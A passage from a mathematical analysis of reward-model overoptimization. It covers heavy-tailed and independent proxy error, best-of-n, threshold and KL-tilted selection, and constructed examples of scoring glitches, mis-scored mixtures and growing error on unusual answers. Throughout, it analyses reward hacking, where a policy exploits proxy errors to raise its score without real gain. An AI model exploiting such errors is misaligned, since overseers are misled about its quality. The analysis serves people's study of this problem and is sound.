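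**Elliptical distributions.** A pair of rewards is jointly elliptical if its density is constant along ellipses of the same shape and orientation. The Gaussian is one example, and others have densities that fall off faster or slower from one ellipse to the next. Subtracting the right multiple of U from V leaves a residual, and plotting that residual against U, with suitable rescaling, turns the ellipses into circles. Flipping the residual's sign leaves each circle unchanged, so positive and negative residuals balance at every score. If the means are finite, g is therefore a straight line.

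Some elliptical distributions are heavy-tailed. For example, dividing both variables in a Gaussian pair by the same suitable random number gives a bivariate Student t distribution. With three degrees of freedom, the tails of both the score and the error fall only as the inverse cube. Yet if the slope is positive, the mean true reward keeps growing in proportion to the mean proxy reward under threshold selection and best-of-n. Tilting does not apply, because exp(bU) has an infinite mean. Heavy tails alone are therefore not enough to cause a downturn. In this distribution, an answer with a huge error usually also has a large residual scale and a large true reward, so the error is far from independent of the true reward.

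A single answer is riskier than in the Gaussian case because the spread of the residual grows with the score. If the correlation is 0.6, the chance that an answer has a below-average true reward approaches 10% as its score increases, compared with zero for a Gaussian pair.

**Calibrated proxies.** A proxy is calibrated if E[V | U = u] = u. For example, answers scoring 3 have an average true reward of 3. The regression curve is then the diagonal, and every rule raises the mean true reward by exactly as much as it raises the mean proxy reward, even though individual scores may be far from the true rewards.

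A proxy is calibrated if its error averages zero at each score, and unbiased if its error averages zero at each level of true reward. Adding independent noise with mean zero to the true reward gives an unbiased proxy, but its high scores overstate the true reward on average. A reward model that outputs the exact expected true reward of each answer, given the text, is calibrated. A real model trained on finite data only approximates this. Its approximation may be worst at the scores that selection favors, so good calibration on ordinary answers is weak evidence of good calibration on the top one in a thousand.

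### Independent error that is Gaussian or log-concave

Now suppose that the error X is independent of the true reward V. If X is Gaussian with variance σ_X², the distribution of V at score u has weights proportional to

P(v) · exp(−(u − v)² / (2σ_X²)).

The only part of the exponent that contains both u and v is uv/σ_X². Raising the score therefore tilts the distribution of V with tilt parameter u/σ_X². As with any exponential tilt, the derivative of the mean with respect to that parameter is the variance, which gives

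g′(u) = Var(V | U = u) / σ_X².

A variance cannot be negative, so independent Gaussian error is harmless for every distribution of true reward, including skewed, bounded, heavy-tailed and two-valued ones. A Gaussian true reward with arbitrary independent error does not rule out a downturn. The earlier formula for that case, g′(u) = 1 − Var(X | U = u)/σ_V², is negative wherever the variance of the error given the score exceeds σ_V².

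The same protection extends to every error with a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave. The uniform, logistic and exponential distributions all qualify. Take two possible true rewards, v₁ < v₂. An answer with score u has error u − v₁ in one case and u − v₂ in the other, so the odds in favor of v₂ are proportional to

f_X(u − v₂) / f_X(u − v₁).

The logarithm of this ratio has derivative (log f_X)′(u − v₂) − (log f_X)′(u − v₁). Because log f_X is concave, its slope at the smaller error, u − v₂, is at least its slope at u − v₁, so the derivative is never negative. A higher score therefore never lowers the odds of the higher true reward, and g cannot fall.

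Log-concavity is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every true reward. If the density is not log-concave, some choice of v₁ and v₂ makes the ratio fall somewhere. If the true reward takes only those two values, g falls there too.

Conditional means rise with the sum of independent log-concave variables. The review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) credits this theorem to Bradley Efron, who published it in 1965. *Upper bounds on the fluctuations* (2023), a paper on random interfaces, states the version for two variables, in which any function that increases in both has a conditional mean that never falls as their sum rises. The theorem requires both variables to be log-concave, but it covers the error X as well as the true reward V, so neither mean falls as the score rises. On average, each extra point of proxy reward therefore splits into true reward and error, with neither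 share negative.

Efron's result also covers whole-number scores, such as the points on a grading rubric, if the squared probability of each number is at least the product of its two neighbors' probabilities. Independence is not essential either, since *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) constructs dependent pairs that are not log-concave and still have the property.

Log-concave error can, however, stop further selection from raising the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out the case of a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus an independent exponential error. Above a score of 1, the weight on each true reward v is proportional to exp(λv), where 1/λ is the standard deviation of the error. These weights don't depend on the score u, so g is flat above 1 and further selection neither helps nor harms. The expected true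 reward rises from 0.50 to 0.58 if the error has a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.90 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

### Heavy-tailed independent error

Every heavy-tailed error violates log-concavity, because a log-concave density must fall at least exponentially in its tails. In the Gaussian model, a very high score usually combines a fairly large V with a fairly large X. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from one very large term than from two medium ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* places the boundary between these two patterns at exponential tails.

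Suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the effect of threshold selection.

| Cut-off | Share of answers kept | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 65% | 62% |
| 1 | 35% | 72% |
| 2 | 13% | 74% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 58% |

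This is overoptimization from independent noise. A right answer passes a cut-off of 10 only if its error is above 9, and a wrong one only if its error is above 10. Under this distribution, the two events are almost equally rare. If the error were Gaussian with the same variance, keeping the top 0.13% would give about 88% right answers, and stricter selection would bring the share as close to 100% as desired.

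In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Kwa and Thomas prove that this return to the starting point is general. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and V has a finite mean. It also assumes that X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does. Finally, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero. Then

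E[V | U > t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The proof starts from the fact that selection weights each true reward v by P(X > t − v), the chance that the error makes up the difference. For moderate values of v, the error's tail is so flat that this chance is nearly the same as P(X > t). The weights are then almost equal, and selection leaves this part of the distribution of V nearly unchanged. The other cases contribute too little to matter:

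- Very negative values of v are rare, and they need an even larger error.
- Values of v close to t or above it are much rarer than errors above t, because V has the lighter tail.
- In between, both V and X would have to be fairly large, which a subexponential error makes much less likely than one huge error.

Exchanging V and X gives the opposite result. If the true reward has the heavier tail, the mean error returns to its starting value, and the true reward accounts for almost all of a very high score. In their summary of earlier work, Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore list a heavy-tailed true reward with light-tailed independent error as a case with no Goodhart effect.

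*On Goodhart's law* studies the same problem through correlations. It proves that when the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation between proxy and true reward among answers above a cut-off becomes negative as the cut-off rises, then approaches zero. An answer with a lower true reward needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and power-law errors that exceed a higher threshold also exceed it by more on average. If the error has density proportional to x^(−β), answers with true reward v that pass a cut-off t exceed it by an average of (t − v)/(β − 2), so the passing answers with the lowest true reward have the highest average proxy scores.

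The paper also reports a numerical calculation for log-normal error, in which the true reward rises, falls and rises again, but it warns that the numbers may be unreliable. Because a log-normal distribution is subexponential and the true reward is bounded, Kwa and Thomas's theorem implies that the average true reward must eventually return to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

### Independence prevents a net loss

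When the error is independent of the true reward V, selection on the proxy can lose its earlier gains but cannot push the mean of V below its starting point. Kwa and Thomas give a one-line proof for threshold selection. If the error is fixed at x, the proxy reaches the threshold t only when V is at least t − x, and the mean of V above any level is at least its overall mean. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average.

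The argument extends to every rule whose weight w(U) never decreases as the score U increases. An answer with true reward v receives an average weight of E[w(v + X)], which never decreases with v. On average, the rule therefore either gives more weight to higher true rewards or weights them all equally.

Under the conditions of Kwa and Thomas's theorem, if the mean true reward ever rises above its starting value, it must later fall back towards it. The theorem also implies that independent error cannot explain an experiment in which strong selection leaves the true reward below its unselected level. Unless that loss is due to sampling noise, the error must depend on the true reward.

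### Independent error under a KL penalty

Exponential tilting is even safer than threshold selection when the error is independent. Because exp(bU) = exp(bV) · exp(bX), the factor for the error cancels from the tilted mean:

E_b[V] = E[V exp(bV)] / E[exp(bV)].

The mean true reward is the same as if the developer had tilted on V directly with the same b. Its derivative with respect to b is the variance of V under the tilt, so the mean never falls as b increases. This holds for any error distribution, including one with several peaks, provided that E[exp(bX)] is finite. However, the error makes the same tilt use more KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the mean true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

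A heavy-tailed error makes E[exp(bX)] infinite, and the penalized objective no longer has an optimal solution. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies achieve an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction raises the probability that the proxy reward U exceeds t to c/t, where c is a constant, and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c to the mean proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

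In the example with right and wrong answers, about one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. Raising the total probability of such answers to one in a thousand adds 15 points to the mean proxy reward, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. With a Gaussian proxy of the same variance, no policy could gain more than about 0.36 points at that divergence. The share of right answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time.

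The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might still rise. They also point out that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible answers, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is relevant only if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

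### What correlation alone guarantees

A developer may know the correlation between the proxy and true rewards but nothing about the shape of the error or its dependence on V. Let w now be the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before. Splitting the true reward into its linear prediction and the residual R gives

true gain = s · (proxy gain) + E[(w − 1)R].

The residual has standard deviation σ_V√(1 − ρ²), and the root mean square of w − 1 is √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the residual can cost at most

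σ_V · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

*Correlated Proxies* derives the previous section's bound by the same step, with the proxy and true rewards swapped, and uses it to argue that developers should penalize √χ² instead of the KL divergence.

The residual is uncorrelated with the proxy, which allows a sharper bound. If selection raises the mean proxy reward by k standard deviations, the part of w − 1 that is linear in U accounts for k² of the chi-squared divergence and cannot affect the residual's average. Hence

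true gain / σ_V ≥ ρk − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − k²).

This is the best possible bound, because a residual that is a negative multiple of the remaining part of w − 1 attains it. Squaring both terms shows that it is positive exactly when the bound in *Correlated Proxies* is positive, so the two bounds guarantee a gain in the same cases.

For best-of-n, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table compares the gain for jointly Gaussian rewards with the lowest gain that the correlation allows, using a Gaussian proxy that has correlation 0.6 with a true reward of standard deviation 1. A different true reward attains the minimum for each n.

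| n | Gain if jointly Gaussian | Lowest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 1.50 | −3.74 |

Correlation alone thus guarantees an improvement only up to seven samples. For the earlier tilt of b = 1, which gains 1.00 when the rewards are jointly Gaussian, the lowest possible gain is −1.8. In that worst case, the mean true reward rises with the score until the score is about 1.4 standard deviations above its mean, then drops steeply. It is below average again for answers that score more than 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which are about 1.2% of all answers. A developer who estimated the correlation from 300 ordinary answers would expect to see about four of these.

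## Constructed examples: mixtures of ordinary and mis-scored responses

Suppose a reward model scores most answers well but badly overrates a small group of them, such as answers containing a certain phrase. The proxy and true rewards might be jointly Gaussian among the ordinary answers and among the overrated ones, but not overall. This mixture can produce overoptimization even if optimizing the proxy within either group alone would keep raising the true reward.

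The reader who criticized the independence assumption of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also gave a reason to expect mixtures. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but elsewhere it may be unrelated or opposed to the true reward. The reader's example was smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike imitations of people outnumber actual people.

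### A weighted average of lines

Let group k make up a share p_k of all answers, and let f_k be the density of its proxy rewards. Its regression curve is a straight line, L_k(u), because the group is Gaussian. Among all answers that score u, the share that comes from group k is

h_k(u) = p_k f_k(u) / Σ_j p_j f_j(u),

and the regression curve of the whole mixture is

g(u) = Σ_k h_k(u) L_k(u).

This formula is Gaussian mixture regression, a standard prediction method. *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017), a robotics paper, gives it in this form, and *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) applies it to the attention mechanism of language models. The curve bends because the weights h_k(u) on the straight lines change with the score.

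With only two groups, write h for the share of mis-scored answers at score u, s₀ and L₀ for the slope and line of the ordinary group, and s₁ and L₁ for those of the mis-scored group. By the product rule,

g′(u) = (1 − h)s₀ + h s₁ + h′(u) · (L₁(u) − L₀(u)).

The first two terms add up to the average slope of the lines. The last term comes from the changing mix of answers. It is negative if mis-scored answers are worse than ordinary answers with the same score and become more common as the score rises. The curve falls wherever this loss exceeds the average slope.

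If the proxy reward has the same standard deviation σ in both groups, and means μ₀ and μ₁, then

h′(u) = h(1 − h)(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ².

The product h(1 − h) is largest when h is one half, so the curve falls fastest around the score at which mis-scored answers start to outnumber ordinary ones. Under the same formula, a mixture is harmless if both groups have the same regression line, because L₁ − L₀ is then zero and the composition doesn't matter. It is also harmless if both groups have the same distribution of scores, because the composition is then the same at every score.

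### Which group takes over at high scores

The logarithm of the odds that an answer with score u is mis-scored is a quadratic in u. With proxy variances σ₀² and σ₁², its leading term is

(u²/2) · (1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²).

At high enough scores, the group with the larger proxy variance therefore makes up nearly all the answers, even if it is rare and has a lower mean score. This holds even if its variance is larger only because its scoring is noisier. If the variances are equal, the quadratic term vanishes and the group with the larger mean dominates at high scores. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that even a fairly small difference in means can let one population dominate above a threshold that is not very high.

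Once one group dominates, g follows that group's line. If the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated within the group, the true reward recovers as selection gets stronger. If they are uncorrelated, it levels off at the group's mean, and if they are negatively correlated, it keeps falling. The correlation over all answers is almost useless for predicting which of these will happen, because the dominant group may be a tiny fraction of all answers.

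### A scoring glitch

Let the true reward V be standard normal, and let the proxy reward U equal V, except that one answer in 1,000, chosen regardless of quality, gets 20 extra points. The correlation between U and V is 0.85. A developer who checked 300 random answers would have a 74% chance of seeing none with the extra points, in which case U would equal V on every answer checked.

A glitched answer practically always outscores every ordinary one. If none of the n answers has the glitch, which has probability 0.999^n, best-of-n picks the truly best answer, with an expected true reward of m_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If k of them have the glitch, it picks the best of those k. Therefore

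E[V of the winner] = 0.999^n · m_n + Σ_{k≥1} P(k glitched) · m_k.

The table shows the result and a variant in which the glitched answers are worse than the others, with a mean true reward of −2 instead of 0.

| n | Chance that a glitched answer wins | True reward without the glitch | With the glitch | With the glitch on worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
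| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 3.50 | 0.88 | −0.95 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 4.38 | 2.51 | 0.51 |

With few samples, the glitch rarely appears, and selection works almost as well as it would with a perfect proxy. The true reward peaks at about 2.29 near n = 135. Beyond that, each extra sample improves the best ordinary answer only slightly, but adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a glitched answer is selected, which loses the benefit of the search.

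At n = 1,000 there is one glitched answer on average. When there is exactly one, it wins whatever its quality, so its expected true reward is zero. The expected true reward of the winning answer is lowest near n = 2,600, at 0.88. By then a glitched answer nearly always wins, so more samples mostly increase the competition among glitched answers. These all have the same bonus, so the proxy ranks them correctly and the true reward starts to rise again.

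This recovery is slow. For large n, best-of-n does about as well as it would with a perfect proxy and a thousandth of the samples. Best-of-n needs about 56,000 samples to return to the level it reached with 135.

In the variant, the true reward is lower at every n by 2 points times the chance that a glitched answer wins. It peaks at 2.09 near n = 85, then falls below zero to a low of −1.01 near n = 3,200. It recovers for the same reason as before, but it takes about 28,000 samples to return to zero and more than 25 million to match the peak.

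Only the variant ends up worse than no selection. Its glitch favors bad answers, so the error depends on the true reward. In the original example the bonus is independent of V, and independent error cannot push the mean true reward below its starting point. The error in that example takes only two values, 0 and 20, so overoptimization from independent error does not require a heavy tail. It does require an error distribution that is not log-concave, but that alone is not enough. If the bonus were 2 points or less, the regression curve would never fall.

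The recovery in both versions depends on how the proxy ranks answers within the glitched group. If glitched answers have ordinary quality but receive scores near 20 that are unrelated to that quality, the true reward is 1.19 at n = 1,000 and falls to zero at n = 10,000, where it stays. If the scores within the group are reversed, so that a glitched answer gets 20 − V, best-of-n picks the worst glitched answer. The true reward is then 1.02 at n = 1,000 and −1.50 at n = 10,000, and it keeps falling. Up to n = 100, these cases are almost indistinguishable from the original, with true rewards between 2.26 and 2.28 at that point. A developer could not tell from the early part of the curve whether the downturn would reverse.

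### The regression curve of the glitch

In the original glitch example, both lines have slope 1, and the glitched line is 20 points lower at every score. Ordinary and glitched answers are equally common at a score of about 10.3. The curve g rises with slope 1 until just below that score, drops by almost 20 points, and then rises with slope 1 again.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe nearly the same curve, which they call "change in regime", a subtype of their extremal effect. In their formula, the true reward equals the proxy plus a constant, and the constant changes at some boundary. Here it changes from 0 to −20. One of their examples is an instrument that reads systematically low in winds faster than it was designed for.

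Almost no answers score near 10.3, where the mean true reward drops, so winning scores jump from about 3 to about 20. Plotting the true reward against the rank of the score removes this gap. In that plot, the mean true reward climbs to about 3 at the 99.9th percentile, then drops to about −3 and climbs through the entire range of quality again within the top 0.1%.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this ranked version of g to analyze best-of-n, and calculates the expected result for every n up to the pool's size from a single pool of scored answers. Once the bonus is large enough to separate the groups, increasing it further does not change the ranked curve, so a bonus of 2,000 points would give the same best-of-n results as a bonus of 20.

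### The same glitch under thresholds and tilting

Threshold selection produces a deeper fall than best-of-n. In the original example, the mean true reward peaks at 2.44 when the cut-off is about 2.4. At a cut-off of 4 it is only 0.13, because few ordinary answers pass and nearly every glitched one does. At 10 it is zero, because the cut-off separates glitched answers from ordinary ones without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The mean recovers only when the cut-off starts to remove glitched answers, and reaches 0.80 at a cut-off of 20.

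Exponential tilting produces no downturn in the original example. The factor exp(20b) applies to every glitched answer regardless of its quality, so tilting raises the mean true reward by exactly b within each group and overall. This agrees with the proof that tilting is safe when the error is independent.

However, most of the KL divergence from tilting comes from making the glitch more common. At b = 0.35, half of the output is glitched, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats, and the mean true reward has risen by only 0.35. Best-of-45 has the same KL divergence but raises the mean true reward by 2.11. Unlike best-of-n, tilting depends on the size of the bonus as well as the ranking.

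Tilting no longer prevents the true reward from falling when the glitched answers are worse. If their mean true reward is −2, the overall true reward rises to 0.13 at b = 0.19, falls to −1.36 at b = 0.58, and returns to zero at b = 2. On the same pair, best-of-n peaks much higher, at 2.09, and has a shallower trough.

### Five possible outputs

A mixture can also consist of a few separate answers, each with a fixed score and quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example in which a model has only five possible outputs:

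| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy ranks a, b and c correctly and is close to the true reward for all three. It overrates d and e, which together make up 4% of outputs. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is still 0.93.

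The best-of-n distribution is exact. If F_i is the total probability of output i and all lower-scoring outputs, then i wins with probability F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n. Adding up the true rewards gives

0.1 + 0.3(0.995^n) + 0.5(0.96^n) − 0.4(0.8^n) − 0.5(0.5^n).

The expected true reward is 0.3085 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.680 at n = 8, where output a is almost never selected and c is selected 55% of the time. As n grows, d increasingly replaces c, and e later replaces d. The expected true reward falls to 0.59 at n = 20 and 0.40 at n = 50. From n = 87 onward it is lower than with no selection, and it approaches 0.1, the true reward of e. It does not recover because the highest-scoring group contains only e, so there are no better outputs in that group to select.

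The paper repeats the calculation with a proxy that has its largest error on a common output instead of a rare one. Output a, which makes up half of all outputs and has a true reward of 0, now scores 0.90, more than any other. Best-of-2 already lowers the expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Because the true reward falls from the start, this is not overoptimization in the sense used here. When the error is rare, the true reward can rise at first because best-of-n is unlikely to sample the mis-scored output until n is large.

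### Right answers, wrong answers and score variance

In mathematics or programming, an answer is often either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0). The two groups then have flat regression lines at 1 and 0, and g(u) is the share of right answers among those that score u. Suppose half of all answers are right and scores are Gaussian within each group, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones.

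The right answers score higher on average, but most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong because the wrong answers' scores vary more. Among answers with the same score, the share that are right peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. When only answers above a cut-off are kept, the share that are right rises from 50% to 67% at a cut-off of about 1.2, then falls to 50% at 3 and 26% at 4. If the two standard deviations were swapped, a high enough cut-off would leave almost only right answers.

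*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports this pattern in actual reward models. The study scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, then simulated best-of-n by drawing repeatedly from those answers. Right answers had higher mean scores and wrong answers often had a larger score variance, although one reward model was an exception. In some settings, accuracy did not rise steadily with n.

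The study suggests that the larger variance may be evidence of frequent reward hacking. Variance is only a rough guide, because unusually low scores increase it as much as unusually high ones. A reward model that gave some wrong answers extremely low scores would also have a larger variance for wrong answers, but those scores would do no harm, because best-of-n depends on the high end of the two distributions.

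A scorer that only passes or fails answers behaves differently. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-n in this case. Let q be the probability that an answer passes, A the share of passing answers that are right, and B the share of failing answers that are right. The accuracy is

A − (1 − q)^n · (A − B),

which rises steadily towards A whenever passing answers are right more often than failing ones. For example, suppose 30% of answers are right, and the scorer passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The accuracy is 45% for best-of-2 and 76% for best-of-10, and it can never exceed 77%. Extra samples stop helping, but they don't hurt, because a wrong answer that passes can only tie with a right one. A downturn requires a scorer that ranks some wrong answers above the right ones.

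### Selection within each prompt

Responses to different prompts also form a mixture, but this doesn't cause overoptimization if each prompt has its own jointly Gaussian pair of rewards and selection happens separately within each prompt. When scores are measured in standard deviations from each prompt's mean, the average of the prompts' regression lines is also a straight line. The weights in this average stay fixed because exactly one response is selected for each prompt, however high or low its scores are.

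Answers to some prompts can still get worse. The earlier example has equal numbers of cooking and legal questions, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. In that example, best-of-1,000 improves the cooking answers by 2.27 and makes the legal answers worse by 0.32, for an average gain of 0.97.

We can therefore rule out this kind of mixing as the cause of a downturn in some experiments. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts, selected within each prompt, measured the gain relative to that prompt's average, and then averaged over prompts. If their curves turn down by more than sampling noise can explain, the rewards cannot be jointly Gaussian within every prompt.

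The argument relies on a special property of the Gaussian model, that the gain on every prompt is a constant times the same function of n. For other distributions, the true reward can move steadily in one direction on each prompt while the average across prompts rises and then falls. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that a language model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Wrong programs sometimes pass, which limits the accuracy of resampling no matter how much compute is used. When wrong programs also carried a penalty, the optimal number of attempts was often below ten, and further attempts lowered the net benefit.

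If attempts are independent and carry no penalty, no single problem can produce this bend. The expected value on one problem is the chance that at least one program passes within n attempts, multiplied by the average value of a passing program. The first factor only grows as n increases, and the second is constant.

Averaging over problems can produce overoptimization, however. Suppose that on half of the problems each attempt passes with probability 0.5 and every passing program is right. On the other half, each attempt passes with probability 0.05 and every passing program is wrong. Count a right program as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no passing program as 0. The average value is 0.23 with one attempt, 0.38 with four and almost zero with 100. A few attempts solve nearly all the easy problems, while further attempts produce wrong programs for more and more of the hard ones.

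### Selection across prompts

Selection can also run over a single pool of answers to many prompts, for example when a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers as training data. *Poolwise* (2026) shows why this differs from selecting among answers to one prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change how its answers rank against each other, so best-of-n and the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers are unchanged. But it can completely change which answers reach the top of the pool.

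As in any mixture, the share of each kind of response in the pool changes with the proxy score. Suppose 90% of answers are to cooking questions and 10% are to legal ones, with the same number of answers per prompt. Within each prompt, proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the true reward rises by 0.6 per point of proxy score. The mean proxy score is 0 for cooking questions and 3 for legal ones, while the mean true reward is 0 for cooking and −1 for legal. The reward model therefore works equally well within prompts of both kinds, but it scores legal answers too high overall.

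| Cut-off | Share of pool kept | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 15% | −0.10 |
| 2.5 | 7.5% | −0.52 |
| 4 | 1.6% | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.42 |

A low cut-off removes mostly poor cooking answers. A higher one removes good cooking answers too and leaves mainly legal answers, which are worse. Once few cooking answers remain, a stricter cut-off selects among the legal answers and the mean rises again.

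Subtracting each prompt's mean score before pooling removes the downturn in this example. Keeping the top 7.5% would then give a mean true reward of 1.03 instead of −0.52. *Poolwise* measures the room for this kind of improvement as "allocation headroom". This is the gap between the average quality of the selected answers and the best average achievable by redistributing places among the prompts, without reordering answers within any prompt.

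A plot of true reward against proxy reward over the pool can therefore mislead about best-of-n. In this example the pooled regression curve falls from 0.63 at a score of 1.4 to −0.75 at a score of 3.1, yet best-of-n within each prompt improves both kinds of answer at every n. *Whether or Where?* avoids the problem by ranking answers within each prompt before averaging over prompts.

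## Constructed examples: error variance that grows away from the training data

A reward model can be right on average about every kind of answer and still cause overoptimization if it is much less accurate about unusual answers than about ordinary ones. Strong selection picks answers with very high scores, and unusual answers are more likely to reach such scores mostly through error.

### Why errors grow on unusual answers

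Suppose a developer fits a straight line that predicts the true reward from one feature, such as length, using m labeled answers. If the labels contain noise with standard deviation σ, the error of the fitted line has variance

σ²(1 + z²)/m

for an answer whose length is z standard deviations from the training average. At z = 5, the typical error is √26, or 5.1, times as large as at the average length. A small mistake in the slope of the line hardly matters near the middle of the data, but its effect grows with distance.

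This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the true relationship is a straight line. Yu and colleagues point out that reward models usually learn from pairs of answers labeled with which one people preferred but not why, so they may reward incidental features such as formatting. More data helps only partly, because developers can collect examples of good answers but can't list every way a bad answer might earn a high score.

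A trained reward model usually gives an answer the same score every time. In this section, error variance therefore means the spread of errors across different answers of the same kind.

### An example with two error variances

Let the true reward V be standard normal, and let the error X have mean zero and be independent of V. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 99% of answers that are ordinary and 5 for the 1% that are unusual. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.82.

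Within each group the rewards are jointly Gaussian, so the regression line has slope 1/(1 + error variance). This slope is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from the true reward. It is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for ordinary answers and 1/26, or about 0.04, for unusual ones. If h(u) is the share of unusual answers among those that score u, then

g(u) = u · (0.8(1 − h(u)) + h(u)/26).

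The regression curve is the score multiplied by the average reliability of the answers with that score. The odds that an answer is unusual are

h/(1 − h) = 0.0022 · exp(0.381u²).

| Score u | Share of unusual answers | Average reliability | Mean true reward g(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
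| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The curve starts with a slope of almost 0.8 and reaches a peak of 2.33 at a score of 3.3. It then falls steeply to a low near a score of 5.7 and rises again with a slope of 1/26. An answer would have to score about 61 to match the earlier peak.

An unusual answer is about 1,250 times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 4, so most answers that score above 4 are unusual, even though unusual answers are rare overall. At a score of exactly 4, the two kinds are almost equally common. The error is probably near 0.8 if the answer is ordinary and near 3.8 if it is unusual, so the variance of the error at this score is large, about 2.9. The earlier formula for a Gaussian true reward with independent error then gives the regression curve a slope of 1 − 2.9, or −1.9, at this score.

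Best-of-n shows the same rise and fall:

| n | Chance that an unusual answer wins | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.33 |
| 100 | 25% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.49 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.77 near n = 65, then falls to a low of about 0.40 near n = 2,500. It then rises again, but matching the peak would take more than 10²⁰ samples. With threshold selection, the true reward peaks at 1.90 at a cut-off of 2.4, which keeps the top 1.9% of answers, and falls to 0.31 at a cut-off of 5.

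Exponential tilting avoids the downturn, as it must when the error is independent, but it yields little true reward per nat of KL divergence. At a tilt of b = 0.61, half of the output is unusual answers, the divergence is 4.1 nats, and the true reward has risen by only 0.61. Best-of-100 raises the true reward by 1.74 at a lower divergence of 3.6 nats.

Whether anyone would notice the downturn depends on how much the error increases. If the error on the unusual answers had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the regression curve would still dip, but only above a score of about 5.5, which only about one answer in a million reaches. A developer who draws a few thousand samples would see a curve that keeps rising.

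### Unusual answers that are also worse

In the example so far, unusual answers are as good on average as ordinary ones. The true reward can lose most of its gain but never falls below its starting point, because the error is independent of V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* assumes this independence deliberately. According to a reply to one of its reviewers, earlier work had already covered proxies whose pursuit damages the real goal, and the paper was meant to show that bad outcomes are possible even without such a conflict.

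However, unusual answers may well be worse than ordinary ones, because text far from the training data is often broken or off topic. Suppose the unusual answers have a mean true reward of −2 and everything else stays the same. The mean true reward without selection is then −0.02. Threshold selection raises it to 1.81 at a cut-off of about 2.3, but the mean falls below its starting value when the cut-off passes 3.5 and reaches −1.62 near a cut-off of 5.5. Best-of-10,000 gives a mean of −1.51.

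Simple checks would not reveal this danger. The correlation between proxy and true reward is still 0.82, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. But the size of the error depends on the true reward, because bad answers are more often unusual and unusual answers have larger errors.

### Larger errors with no downturn

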